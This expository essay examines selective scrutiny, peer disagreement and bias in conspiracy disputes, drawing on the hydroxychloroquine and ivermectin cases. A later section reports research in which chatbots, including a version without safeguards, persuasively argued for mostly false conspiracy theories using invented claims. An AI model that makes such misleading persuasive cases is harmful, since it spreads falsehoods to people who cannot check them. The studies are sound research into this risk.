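Debunkers often work through a list of odd details that believers say only a plot could explain, and look for an innocent explanation of each. Finding one supports the official account, so failing to find one counts against it. How much it counts again depends on the detection rate. Suppose a debunker is 90% confident that some detail has an innocent explanation, counting a mistaken witness as one. If the debunker would find such an explanation 80% of the time, a failed search should lower that confidence to 64%, but if the debunker would find it only 20% of the time,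 confidence should fall only to 88%. A geologist who can't explain a flight of stone steps on the seabed should therefore be much more troubled than someone who has never studied rocks.

A single failure means even less when it comes from a long list. Suppose there are twenty details, all innocent, and the debunker has a 0.8 probability of explaining each one. The chance of explaining all twenty is about 1%, and on average four will remain unexplained. Now suppose instead that a plot left exactly one real trace among the twenty, which nobody could explain innocently. If *k* details remain unexplained, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of this plot by *k*/4. One unexplained detail divides the odds by four, because even a debunker who was right that every detail was innocent would usually fail to explain more than one. Eight unexplained details would double the odds.

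Believers who present the one unexplained detail as proof are ignoring the other nineteen. Debunkers are more likely to make the mistake that the word puzzle encourages. Each explanation they find is a clear success, and after each failure they can tell themselves they are probably missing something. That is often true, but a debunker who says it eight times out of twenty and never becomes less confident is treating failed searches as no evidence.

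To do better, debunkers need to estimate their detection rate. They could try to explain odd details from cases others have already solved, without looking up the answers, and count how often they succeed. The solved cases would have to be about as hard as the new ones. Believers tend to repeat details that have stumped people before, so a debunker should expect to explain a smaller share of those than of details picked at random.

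## How camps with opposite defaults examine each other

Ruth's neighbour Owen supports the campaign group and thinks the regulator works for the pesticide's manufacturer. He accepts the group's report but checks the regulator's line by line, and finds the same three faults that Ruth found in the group's. Between them, they have found every fault in both reports, but neither will learn what is wrong with the report they trust unless they listen to the other.

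### What believers distrust

Owen doesn't think of himself as credulous, and in one sense he isn't. Psychologists use "conspiracy mentality" to mean a general readiness to suspect that powerful people are secretly in control. In *Using Power as a Negative Cue*, Imhoff, Lamberty and Klein (2018) tested whether people with this outlook distrust sources for being powerful. They surveyed 275 people and ran three experiments with 884 more, asking about sources of historical knowledge. People higher in conspiracy mentality found powerful sources less credible and powerless sources more credible.

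Believers found an amateur historian about as credible as a professional one, while people low in conspiracy mentality trusted the professional much more. In *People with a conspiracy mentality show less of a bias*, an interview with Dolan (2018), Imhoff said he had expected believers to prefer the amateur, but they seemed to ignore who the source was. He accepts that this makes them the less biased group, but thinks people need some bias towards experts because nobody can check everything personally. The studies measured an outlook that people already had, so they can't show whether it causes the distrust.

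Believers don't distrust all institutions equally. In *Paranoid beliefs and conspiracy mentality are associated with different forms of mistrust*, a study of three nations, people higher in conspiracy mentality had less trust in political institutions (r = −0.34) and slightly more trust in informal sources (r = 0.13). Conspiracy mentality was hardly related to trust in scientific institutions.

Believers also sometimes take more advice than they say they do. *Advice-taking in carbon footprint assessments* (Sancar, Nera and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Altay and colleagues in which people estimated things like the flying distance between two cities, then could revise their estimates after seeing someone else's. Believers used the advice as much as anyone else. Sancar and colleagues chose a more contentious subject, asking 550 people in the Netherlands and Türkiye to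 estimate a flight's carbon footprint. People generally gave more weight to an expert's advice than to another participant's, but this difference was smaller among those with stronger conspiracy beliefs.

Believers also tend to overrate their own abilities. Pennycook, Binnendyk and Rand ran eight studies with 4,181 American adults for *Overconfidently conspiratorial* (2025). Conspiracy believers overestimated how well they had done on tests of numeracy and perception, even after the analysis allowed for their actual scores. They also thought they were in the majority 93% of the time, although a majority of participants believed the conspiracy claims in only 12% of cases. Pennycook told Ars Technica, for *Conspiracy theorists don’t realize they’re on the fringe* (2025), that he had expected the overconfidence but not how much believers overestimated agreement with their views.

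Both errors could make a weak case look well tested. If Owen overestimates how often he catches faults, he will be too reassured when he searches the campaign group's report and finds none. If he also thinks most people have looked at the same evidence and agree with him, he will feel even surer. But the tests measured skill with numbers and images, so they are only indirect evidence about how people rate their fault-finding. PsyPost's *Conspiracy believers tend to overrate their cognitive abilities* adds that the online samples may have missed the most committed believers, who may not want to take part in university research.

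### The hydroxychloroquine paper

In spring 2020, many people believed that hydroxychloroquine, a cheap malaria drug, cured COVID-19 and that health authorities were suppressing it. President Trump had praised it, and its best-known scientific champion was Didier Raoult, a microbiologist in Marseille. On 22 May, *The Lancet* published a study of about 96,000 patients in 671 hospitals, which found that patients given hydroxychloroquine or the related drug chloroquine were more likely to die. The data came from Surgisphere, a small American company that said it collected hospital records from around the world. Within days, the World Health Organization paused its trial of hydroxychloroquine.

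Raoult dismissed the paper almost at once, mainly because it contradicted what he had seen in his own hospital. He was right to reject it, but he hadn't identified what was wrong with it. James Watson, a statistician at a research unit in Bangkok, organised an open letter that more than a hundred researchers signed. They pointed out that the paper didn't name the hospitals, that Surgisphere hadn't released its data, and that patients on different continents were implausibly alike. Journalists at *The Guardian* noticed that the paper reported more deaths in Australia than the country had recorded by that date. Surgisphere replied that it had assigned an Asian hospital to the wrong continent.

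Watson's unit was running a trial to see whether these drugs could prevent COVID-19, so the result was unwelcome as well as surprising. This may have made the researchers look harder, but their criticisms didn't depend on any hopes for the drugs, since anyone could compare the Australian figures.

On 4 June, three of the paper's four authors retracted it because Surgisphere, the company founded by the fourth, wouldn't give independent reviewers the full data. The retraction established only that nobody could verify the data, but that was enough to make the paper worthless as evidence.

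Some of the drug's supporters treated the retraction as a vindication. But it removed evidence that the drug was harmful without providing any evidence that it worked. If the paper had multiplied someone's odds that hydroxychloroquine was dangerous by five, the retraction was a reason to divide them by five, but not to lower them further. The day after the retraction, researchers running the British RECOVERY trial announced that they had found no benefit. In the final results, 27% of the hospital patients who received hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days, compared with 25% of those who received usual care. The difference could easily have been due to chance, so the trial didn't confirm the *Lancet* paper's claim about deaths either.

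Supporters had been less demanding about their own side's evidence. In March 2020, Raoult's team had published a small study that seemed to show hydroxychloroquine clearing the virus. The study left out six of the 26 patients who started on the drug, including three who went into intensive care and one who died. This resembles the third fault in the pesticide reports, which left out the workers who quit. Critics pointed out the omission within days, but the journal's publisher didn't retract the study until December 2024.

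### The ivermectin trials

With ivermectin, a drug for parasitic infections, the sides were reversed. Its supporters had favourable studies, and its critics had reason to look for faults in them. One of the most influential studies was an Egyptian trial, posted online in November 2020 before peer review, which reported a huge reduction in deaths.

Jack Lawrence, a student in London, found the first problems the following year. A lecturer had assigned him the paper as coursework, so he hadn't set out to debunk ivermectin. He noticed that much of the introduction seemed to be copied from elsewhere, with some words clumsily replaced by synonyms. This made him suspicious enough to examine the data. Some patients appeared to have died before the study began, and some records looked like copies of others. The website that hosted the paper withdrew it in July 2021.

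Lawrence and four other researchers then checked more of the ivermectin trials. That October, the BBC reported that more than a third of the 26 major trials they had examined contained serious errors or signs of possible fraud. By this stage, the researchers were clearly searching because they distrusted the trials. The faults were still real, but it is hard to know how unusual that proportion is unless someone searches trials of other drugs with equal suspicion.

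The withdrawn trial also affected research that relied on it. Andrew Hill, a pharmacologist at the University of Liverpool, and his colleagues had pooled the results of 24 trials and reported that ivermectin cut deaths by more than half. When they repeated the analysis without the suspect trials and those with a high risk of bias, they no longer found clear evidence that the drug saved lives.

Even this didn't show that the drug was useless. That required better trials, such as the TOGETHER trial in Brazil, which gave 1,358 outpatients either ivermectin or a placebo. In the ivermectin group, 14.7% needed hospital admission or a long stay in an emergency unit, compared with 16.3% of the placebo group. The results were compatible with anything from a 30% reduction in that risk to a 16% increase, so they ruled out the large benefit reported in the early trials but not a small one. Ivermectin's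 supporters examined this trial closely and objected that patients had received too little of the drug, too late.

Ivermectin's critics also made mistakes. In September 2021, *Rolling Stone* and several other outlets repeated an Oklahoma doctor's claim that ivermectin overdoses were filling emergency rooms, so that people with gunshot wounds had to wait. One hospital where the doctor had worked replied that it hadn't treated any such overdoses. A phone call could have exposed the problem, but the story fitted what many journalists already thought of people who took ivermectin. Scott Alexander wrote a long review of the trials that was largely unfavourable to the drug, and ivermectin's defenders found mistakes in it, including in how it combined the results of different trials.

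Surgisphere was involved in both cases. In April 2020, it had also supplied the data for a paper that claimed ivermectin greatly reduced deaths. Carlos Chaccour, a physician in Barcelona who was preparing his own ivermectin trial, hoped the drug might work, but he questioned the data because the numbers of African patients were implausible. So people sometimes check evidence for conclusions they would welcome, particularly if they plan to base their own research on it.

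### Whether opposite biases help the group

In both cases, the two camps together exposed more faults than either would have alone. Philosophers have used computer models to ask whether a group might learn more because its members are biased.

*Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* (Gabriel and O'Connor, 2024) simulates agents choosing between two options with unknown success rates, like doctors choosing between treatments. Each agent tries whichever option currently seems better, updates its beliefs on the results, and shares them with the agents it is connected to. Biased agents may ignore a result they hear about, especially if their current beliefs make it improbable. In these simulations, moderate bias often made the group more likely to settle on the better option.

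This happens because unbiased agents can agree too soon. Suppose an old treatment cures half of all patients. A new one cures 60%, but nobody knows this yet. Ten doctors have hopes for the new treatment, and one of them tries it on ten patients. The chance that it cures four or fewer is about one in six. If all ten doctors trust such a result, they may go back to the old treatment and never learn that the new one is better. But if each of the other nine has a 20% chance of ignoring the result and trying the new treatment anyway, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. That doctor's results can then correct the others' mistake.

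Stronger bias does harm. If agents refuse to consider any result they find too improbable, those who start out wrong may never consider the evidence that would correct them, and the group can split permanently. Moderate bias helps only if stubborn agents eventually give in.

Similarly, researchers who doubted the *Lancet* paper on hydroxychloroquine wanted to continue their trials, which provided much better evidence than the paper had. Watson's colleagues eventually found a hint that the drug might slightly reduce the risk of catching COVID-19, which they couldn't have done if everyone had accepted in May 2020 that it was killing people.

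The model leaves out several things that matter in disputes about conspiracy theories. Its agents ignore unwelcome results but don't look for faults in them. They also run real tests and report everything they find, whereas a campaigner may do neither. Most importantly, they are all trying to answer the same question and can eventually recognise the answer. But if Owen believes that the regulator controls the laboratories, another trial from one of them may not change his mind.

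### Fact-checking by users

In 2021, Twitter started Birdwatch, a pilot programme in which opposing camps could check each other in public. Users wrote notes on tweets they thought were misleading and rated how helpful one another's notes were. Allen, Martel and Rand (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other*, found that users were more likely to write negative notes about tweets from the other political side, and to rate that side's notes as unhelpful. Partisanship predicted these judgments much better than the content of the tweets or notes did.

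This is selective scrutiny outside the laboratory. Allen, Martel and Rand point out that it doesn't show the notes were wrong. If each side flags the other's false tweets, most false tweets may still get flagged. The ratings are a greater problem, because a site that simply counts votes will favour whichever side has more raters.

Birdwatch's successor, Community Notes on X, is designed to correct for this. Its algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, works out how much of a note's support comes from people who share its viewpoint, and publishes the note only if enough support remains without that share. For example, suppose 90% of left-wing raters and 10% of right-wing raters find one note helpful, while 70% of both groups find a second note helpful. If 90 out of 100 raters are left-wing, the first note gets 82% and the second only 70%. If both groups have equal weight,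 the first gets 50% and the second still gets 70%. The real algorithm is more complicated, but it favours the second note for the same reason.

Notes that pass this test seem fairly accurate. Researchers led by John Ayers at the University of California San Diego examined 205 published notes about COVID-19 vaccines in 2024 and judged 97.5% of them entirely accurate. Even when notes need agreement across camps, one camp can be criticised more than the other. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) found that Community Notes flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, and that this wasn't because more Republicans used the site.

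However, most proposed notes never appear. A correct note about a bitterly disputed claim may stay hidden because one camp won't call it helpful. The system is therefore least useful where the camps' defaults are furthest apart, such as when one camp thinks the other is covering up a crime.

### Whether believers accept good criticism

Someone who finds a real fault in a conspiracy theory still has to get believers to consider it. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that believers had rarely heard good criticism of their own reasons. Believers might know more about the theory than the person arguing with them, and different people believe the same theory for different reasons. Psychologists had often assumed that getting believers to consider such criticism was nearly hopeless, on the grounds that the beliefs satisfy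 needs that evidence can't.

Their two main experiments used a chatbot, GPT-4 Turbo, that could draw on a huge range of information. The 2,190 American participants each described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The chatbot condensed this into a single statement, and participants rated their confidence in the statement from 0 to 100. Some then had three rounds of conversation with the chatbot, which was instructed to argue against the theory, starting from the reasons they had given. The others discussed a neutral subject with it, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

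In the first experiment, confidence fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory with the chatbot than among the others, and 27% of them ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the others. In the second experiment, confidence fell by 12.3 points more among those who discussed their theory. The effect showed no sign of having faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

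Many believers, then, do respond to specific criticism, although most still leaned towards their theory afterwards. It is less clear whether they would have held on to a true theory. About 1% of participants happened to name a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's mind-control experiments, and their confidence didn't fall on average. But there were so few of them that the result was consistent with anything from an average fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

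### Facts, tone and trust

The conversations combined evidence with politeness, attention and the novelty of talking to a machine. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested which of these mattered by changing one at a time. With the usual instructions, the chatbot lowered confidence by 10.9 points. The fall was about the same when the researchers warned people that the chatbot would try to persuade them (9.1), presented the conversation as a debate (11.9), or told the chatbot to inform people without trying to persuade them (11.6).

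When the chatbot had to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument, their confidence in the theory fell by only 3.8 points. The chatbot still told them that the theory was false, but relied more on stories and appeals to empathy. In a second experiment, a single tailored message lowered confidence by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation.

These comparisons could reliably detect only large differences, so warning people about the chatbot's aim might have reduced the effect by a quarter without the experiment detecting it. But the evidence that facts matter is strong. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues add to it in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a study of 1,224 Americans who believed at least one such theory. Some talked to a chatbot that argued against the theory, while others simply read that their belief was a dangerous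 conspiracy theory. The conversation lowered confidence by 9.3 points more than the label did.

Rabb and colleagues also show why a standard rebuttal might not address a believer's reasons. When participants explained why they believed in the "Great Replacement", a supposed plot to replace white populations, 60% of the different claims they made came from only one person each. A debunker who had prepared answers to the popular arguments would have had no answer to most of these.

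Trust in the source made some difference. Costello and colleagues' 2026 paper pooled three experiments with 2,594 people who had rated their trust in AI beforehand. The more they trusted it, the more their confidence in the conspiracy theory fell, but even among people well below average in trust, confidence fell by about 10.7 points more than among similar people who had discussed something else. Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested with 955 people whether the messenger had to be an AI. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that the conversations worked whether people thought they were talking to a machine or a person.

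This fits the source-reliability model, in which checkable arguments can persuade people who don't trust whoever makes them. But distrusting AI in general is different from thinking that this chatbot works for the conspirators, and nobody in these experiments heard from the agency they accused. Owen might listen to a chatbot's defence of the pesticide and still refuse to read the same defence on the regulator's website.

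### When there is little evidence to offer

If chatbots change minds mainly through facts, they should struggle with new theories that no one has investigated yet. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested this within days of two shootings in the United States, the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the chatbot lowered people's belief in the theories by 7.0 points after the first shooting and 7.5 after the second. It also worked better than a plain list of the known facts.

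After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the chatbot used less evidence and reasoning than it had with older theories. It more often said that it was too early to know, and asked more questions. People became less confident that there had been a plot, but their trust in the official explanation did not reliably increase. This seems reasonable, since there was hardly any official explanation at the time.

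Advice to wait for evidence can make people more accurate, but it can also make them more doubtful in general. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* describes a chatbot that asked people why they believed a conspiracy theory and what reservations they had, without offering any facts. Their belief weakened, as it did when people reflected on their reasons without a chatbot. But when other participants thought about their reservations, their confidence in ordinary claims, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, fell by about the same amount. Reflection therefore seems to have lowered confidence in general, without helping people tell which beliefs deserved it. The most conspiracy-minded participants didn't change their minds.

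A similar worry applies to theories that nobody discussed. In Costello and colleagues' 2024 experiment, participants' confidence in other conspiracy theories they had believed fell by 9.4 points after a debunking conversation and by 3.3 after a neutral one. The participants hadn't heard any arguments about those theories, so they can't have been responding to faults in them. They may have learned something general about weak evidence, or they may just have become more willing to reject theories. Since nearly all of the theories were false, either change would look like an improvement.

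Outside experiments, people have to choose to have the conversation. In *Debunkbot Analysis*, Dollman (2025) examined data from a public website where anyone could argue with the chatbot. Of those who finished and shared their data, 61% became less certain of their theory, 23% didn't change, and 17% became more certain. There was no comparison group. The visitors were unusually educated and mostly Democrats, and some were probably joking. About a third of those who finished withheld their data, and Dollman suspects they include the people researchers would most like to study.

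### Chatbots that argue for a conspiracy theory

Believers' willingness to change their minds is encouraging only if good arguments move people more than bad ones do. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. Each of the 3,996 participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued either for or against it. The researchers checked the theories separately and classified about nine in ten as false.

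In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, arguments against a conspiracy theory lowered belief in it by 12.1 points and arguments for it raised belief by 13.6. The ordinary version produced similar results. Participants rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger, although about a quarter of the relevant factual claims in those arguments were false.

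People who hear a confident, detailed case usually can't check it during the conversation, so they respond to what look like facts, whether or not they are true. Believers who change their minds after talking to a chatbot therefore show that they are open to argument, but not that they can tell a sound criticism from an invented one. Accuracy still made some difference. Arguments against the theories were more likely than arguments for them to change someone's belief by 40 points or more (16% of people, compared with 7%). When a chatbot later corrected the false claims, people who had heard the case for a theory ended up believing it less than they had at the start.

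In the third experiment, the chatbot was told to use only accurate arguments. Its arguments against the theories worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points, but its arguments for them raised belief by only 4.6 points. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to support a theory, it didn't really try, and often ended up arguing against the theory. Even when it did try, it was less persuasive than before. Requiring the chatbot to be accurate gave the truth an advantage without listeners having to become any better at judging.

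In a fourth experiment, newer models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly followed instructions to promote the theories, and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued the opposite, and belief fell by 14 points.

Even in the quarter of conversations where the chatbot's claims were most accurate, people who heard the case for a theory came to believe it more. The chatbot could still mislead them by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context that explained them. Ruth and Owen can do the same to each other without meaning to. Each can list three true criticisms of one report, and anyone who hears only Ruth or only Owen will get a misleading impression of which report is better.

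## What finding the other side's faults says about who is right

Ruth and Owen try to settle their argument by counting the faults in each side's case. Each side has now put its whole case about the pesticide in a dossier, and each dossier contains four real faults, though neither neighbour knows this. Ruth finds 75% of the faults in the work of people she distrusts and 25% of those in the work of people she trusts, so she can expect to find three in the campaign group's dossier and one in the regulator's. If she divides each count by the matching detection rate, she gets 3/0.75 and 1/0.25, which is four faults in each. Owen's rates for the two dossiers are reversed, so he can expect to find one fault in the campaign group's and three in the regulator's.

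The correction is right only on average. If Ruth's chance of finding each fault doesn't depend on whether she finds the others, she will find more faults in the campaign group's dossier 89% of the time and more in the regulator's only 3% of the time. Almost a third of the time she will find no faults in the regulator's dossier, and dividing zero by 0.25 gives a corrected estimate of zero. If she finds two there, the corrected estimate is eight. If she finds exactly one, she can hardly tell whether the dossier contains four faults, as it does, or only two, because the chance of finding exactly one is 42% with four faults and 38% with two.

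### Why the rates are hard to know

To work out her detection rate, Ruth would have to know how many faults she had missed. A colleague could plant known faults in a copy of the regulator's dossier and see how many she found, but she would read more suspiciously if she knew about the test. She could also compare her list with Owen's. Suppose the regulator's next dossier is much longer, and Owen finds twelve faults in it, three of which Ruth had found on her own. This suggests that she finds about a quarter of the faults in a dossier. The estimate is probably too high, since faults that one reader notices tend to be ones that other readers notice too. Ruth would also have to accept that Owen's twelve faults are real.

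If she instead guesses what share of faults she catches, a modest error can determine the result of the comparison. Suppose she thinks she catches half the faults in work she trusts. She will then count the one fault she found in the regulator's dossier as two, and conclude that it has half as many faults as the other dossier.

Counting faults also ignores how much each one matters, which depends partly on how the argument is structured. Suppose a dossier has three independent lines of evidence, each of which multiplies the odds of its conclusion by three. Together they multiply the odds by 27, and if one fails, the other two still multiply them by nine. Suppose another dossier gets the same factor of 27 from a single set of blood tests. If the laboratory invented the results, that one fault removes all the dossier's support. Ruth has a 75% chance of missing any given fault in the regulator's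 dossier, so if it contains a fatal one, she may miss it.

### Disagreement between peers

Owen has read both dossiers too, and he thinks the regulator is lying. Philosophers disagree about how much this should matter to Ruth if Owen is her epistemic peer. Kelly, in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, counts two people as peers on a question if they are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments, and equal in qualities such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. Matheson, in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, counts them as peers if they are in equally good positions to judge the question, and so are equally likely to be right.

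Ruth and Owen aren't yet peers in Kelly's sense, because each knows of faults that the other missed. If they swap lists, together they can expect to know about 3.25 of the four faults in each dossier, and part of their disagreement may disappear. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, describes two people who reasonably hold opposite opinions because they have different evidence. When they find that their combined evidence favours neither side, both should suspend judgment. The case is harder if Ruth and Owen know all the same things and still disagree.

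Conciliatory views say that peers who disagree should usually move their opinions substantially towards each other's. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, gives the example of two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each owes $43, and the other gets $45. When they have checked past disagreements with a calculator, each has been right equally often. Neither is more tired or has drunk more wine than the other. Most philosophers agree that the friend who got $43 should now be much less sure of it, and not significantly surer of $43 than of $45.

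The equal weight view is a simple form of conciliation. It holds that if one person gives a claim a probability of 0.2 and a peer gives it 0.8, both should move to 0.5. Christensen doesn't think conciliation always means averaging. If someone is 92% confident of a claim and finds that a peer has independently reached 91%, the agreement is a reason to become more confident, not less.

Kelly objects that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose one person says the probability is 0.2 and another says 0.8, and the evidence supports 0.2. It seems wrong that both should move equally far when only the second misread the evidence. Or suppose two peers say 0.7 and 0.9 when the evidence supports 0.3. They compromise on 0.8, and the equal weight view seems to make their shared mistake reasonable.

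Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, is that people should consider both the original evidence and their peers' opinions of it. He imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof of a famous conjecture. One colleague after another, each working independently, examines the proof and declares it unsound, until the whole profession has done so. The mathematician should become slightly less certain of the conjecture after the first verdict, and by the end should no longer be nearly certain, even though the proof is valid. But a valid proof is very strong evidence, so one colleague's mistake shouldn't count for as much as the proof. This is softer than Kelly's position in the earlier paper, where he compared peers to equally good chess players, who don't always draw, and argued that a peer's disagreement does not in itself make it less reasonable to keep a belief one has thoroughly examined.

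Christensen replies that conciliation is only a way of responding to one piece of evidence, the disagreement. Someone who misread the original evidence and then compromised correctly has still misread it, so a conciliationist needn't consider the result reasonable. *More Hope for Conciliationism* describes the puzzle that people seem to ignore part of their evidence whether they revise their opinion or keep it.

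### Judging an opponent independently

According to Christensen, the main division is over a principle called Independence. Under this principle, when Ruth decides how much Owen's opinion about the pesticide is worth, she should leave out the reasoning behind her own. Otherwise she could argue that the pesticide is safe, that Owen is therefore wrong, and that she needn't take his disagreement seriously. A layperson could dismiss every expert in a field this way.

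The philosopher Adam Elga's argument for equal weight, which Kelly quotes, fits debunkers especially well. Suppose that whenever you disagree with a peer, you may be 70% confident that the peer is wrong. After a hundred disagreements you should expect to have been right in about seventy, and so conclude that you are the better judge, even though nobody has checked any of the answers. Kelly agrees that such a policy would be absurd, but denies that his view recommends it. His total evidence view lets people favour their own opinion in the particular disputes where they have in fact read the evidence better, but not in every dispute just because the opinion is their own.

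Independence has problems too. Suppose one friend says that each share of the bill is $450, which is more than the whole bill. The other may ignore this answer, however good the friend's record is. Kelly can explain this easily, since the size of the bill is overwhelming evidence against the answer. Christensen and Elga also think the answer can be dismissed, but they need a further explanation. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) offers new counterexamples to the principle and defends a revised version. *From Independence to Conciliationism* argues against the step from Independence to conciliation, while *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* argues that something close to equal weight survives Kelly's criticism.

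### Having a fault and having a tally

Suppose Ruth shows Owen that the campaign group's dossier misquotes a letter. They can check the letter, much as the two friends can use a calculator. If Owen agrees that the quotation is wrong, they no longer disagree about it, and both should think less of the argument that relied on it. If he looks at the same words and denies it, an equal weight view implies that Ruth should doubt her own reading, unless his denial is as absurd as the $450 share, whereas the total evidence view lets her stay fairly confident if she has read the letter correctly.

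She has not shown in either case that Owen is a worse judge than she is. Each of them was likely to miss any given fault in the dossier they trusted. If she thought less of his judgement for missing the misquotation, she would have to think less of her own for the faults she missed in the regulator's dossier.

Now suppose Ruth has forgotten the details and remembers only that she found one fault in the regulator's dossier and three in the other. Owen remembers the reverse. If Ruth treats her tally as a sign that her side argues better, she makes something like the mistake Elga describes, since opposite defaults would produce these two tallies whichever side was better. On the equal weight view, Ruth and Owen should each move halfway towards the other's view. Under Independence, Ruth can't rank Owen's tally below hers because she thinks his side is wrong. The total evidence view doesn't support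 her tally either, because the dossiers contain four faults each. She should stop believing that the regulator's dossier has fewer faults, but she can go on believing that the pesticide is safe if she has other reasons to.

### "They are biased, so I may discount them"

Ruth could reply that Owen isn't her peer because he is biased. Philosophers on both sides of the debate accept that bias can be a good reason to discount someone's opinion. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) asks how often people are entitled to discount opinions for this reason, and considers four ways to conclude that an opponent is biased.

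One way to argue that an opponent is biased is to reason that I am right, so my opponent is wrong, and since my opponent is clever and well informed, bias must explain the mistake. This would work equally well against people who know far more than I do, so it can't be a good argument. Another way is to point to evidence so strong that only a biased person could resist it. For example, some members of the Flat Earth Society know about the photographs from space and still think the Earth is flat. Ballantyne accepts the second argument but thinks that few of the disputes people care about involve such overwhelming evidence.

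People can also accuse someone of bias by pointing to something that tends to distort judgment. In an example Ballantyne takes from Christensen, you hear two students play in a music contest and think Kirsten was much better than Aksel. The man beside you thinks the opposite, and turns out to be Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without relying on your own view of the music. But the case is less clear if he is also a professional judge trained to avoid favouring his own students. Ballantyne argues that anyone who makes this kind of accusation should first look for anything that might counteract the bias, which people rarely do when someone disagrees with them.

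The last way is to conclude that the other side must be biased because mine isn't. The philosopher Richard Fumerton admits to reasoning like this. He thinks he knows himself better than many other academics know themselves, and that this gives him a more neutral view of politics and philosophy.

### The bias blind spot

Research on how people judge their own biases makes that kind of confidence hard to justify. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross had 24 Stanford students read neutral descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75. Stanford students might be less biased than the average American, so another 30 students compared themselves with their classmates. The gap was smaller, with averages of 5.05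 for themselves and 5.85 for the average classmate, but classmates can't, on average, be less biased than the average classmate.

The second group rated themselves as slightly more prone than their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take, although this difference could have been chance. People eventually notice these failings in themselves, but a biased judgment feels like any other judgment. A survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport gave similar results to the student surveys.

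In a follow-up study by Pronin and colleagues, participants who had rated themselves as better than average insisted that their ratings were accurate, even after being told how this common bias could have affected them. In a final study, people who had done well or badly on a test judged how valid it was. They thought a fellow participant's self-serving verdict was biased, but not their own equally self-serving one.

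These studies show that people underestimate their own bias compared with other people's, but an accusation of bias can still be true. Ruth may be right that Owen is biased and wrong only about herself. Ballantyne warns that an accusation can "explode in our hands" if the same bias affects the accuser, and selective scrutiny, the bias at issue here, affects both neighbours.

Ballantyne compares someone who knows about the blind spot to a pilot who knows that thin air at high altitude can impair her reasoning without her noticing. Her fuel calculation may look perfect, but she shouldn't rely on it until she has checked an oxygen meter. Similarly, Ruth can't rule out bias just because she doesn't notice any in herself. In Christensen's example, he has taken a pill that may have distorted his algebra. He should doubt his answer to a problem, but a bystander who hasn't taken the pill can ignore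 the pill and work the problem out. In the same way, Ruth's tendency to go easy on the regulator gives her a reason to doubt her verdict on its dossier, but it isn't a fault in the dossier.

### Why opponents look biased

Self-flattery explains part of the blind spot, but Pronin, Gilovich and Ross argue in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* that disagreement also contributes. People assume that they see things as they are and that reasonable people will agree with them. When an informed person disagrees, bias seems the obvious explanation. In one experiment that Ballantyne describes, American and Canadian students who opposed the invasion of Iraq saw a larger role for self-interest in the US president's decision than supporters did.

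Kelly suggests in his 2022 book *Bias* that this reaction follows partly from what bias is. He understands bias as a systematic departure from some standard, such as the truth. If Ruth thinks the regulator is honest, and Owen keeps concluding that it has lied, from her point of view his mistakes all run in one direction. She has to think he is biased, even if she knows nothing about how he forms his opinions. For the same reason, he has to think she is biased.

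Kelly's account makes these accusations easier to understand but less useful in an argument. If Ruth calls Owen biased only because he keeps disagreeing with her, her accusation depends on her being right about the regulator, so it can't also support her view. If Owen owned shares in a company that makes a rival pesticide, that would be independent evidence of bias, because Ruth could discover it without knowing whether the regulator had lied.

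### Where the camps may really differ

Ruth and Owen could be equally biased without being equally likely to be right. They could compare their camps by counting only the faults that hostile readers found. If Ruth found nine faults in the campaign group's dossier and Owen found three in the regulator's, and each catches 75% of the faults in work they distrust, the dossiers probably contain about twelve faults and four. Even if they didn't know the rate, they could tell that the campaign group's dossier has about three times as many faults, as long as the rate is the same for both readers. They need to have searched equally hard, and someone neutral should throw out any objections that aren't real faults. Critics often search one side's work much harder than the other's. They have combed through the Warren Commission's report since 1964, while many rival theories about the Kennedy assassination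 have had much less attention.

A track record can also favour one side. Suppose that 40 earlier disputes between the regulator and the campaign group were settled by evidence that both Ruth and Owen accept, such as a manufacturer's confession, and that the regulator was right in 34 of them. Ruth then has a good reason to trust the regulator more in the next dispute. This reason satisfies Independence because it doesn't depend on what she thinks about this pesticide. But disputes settled by such evidence may not be typical, and they would not include any successful cover-ups.

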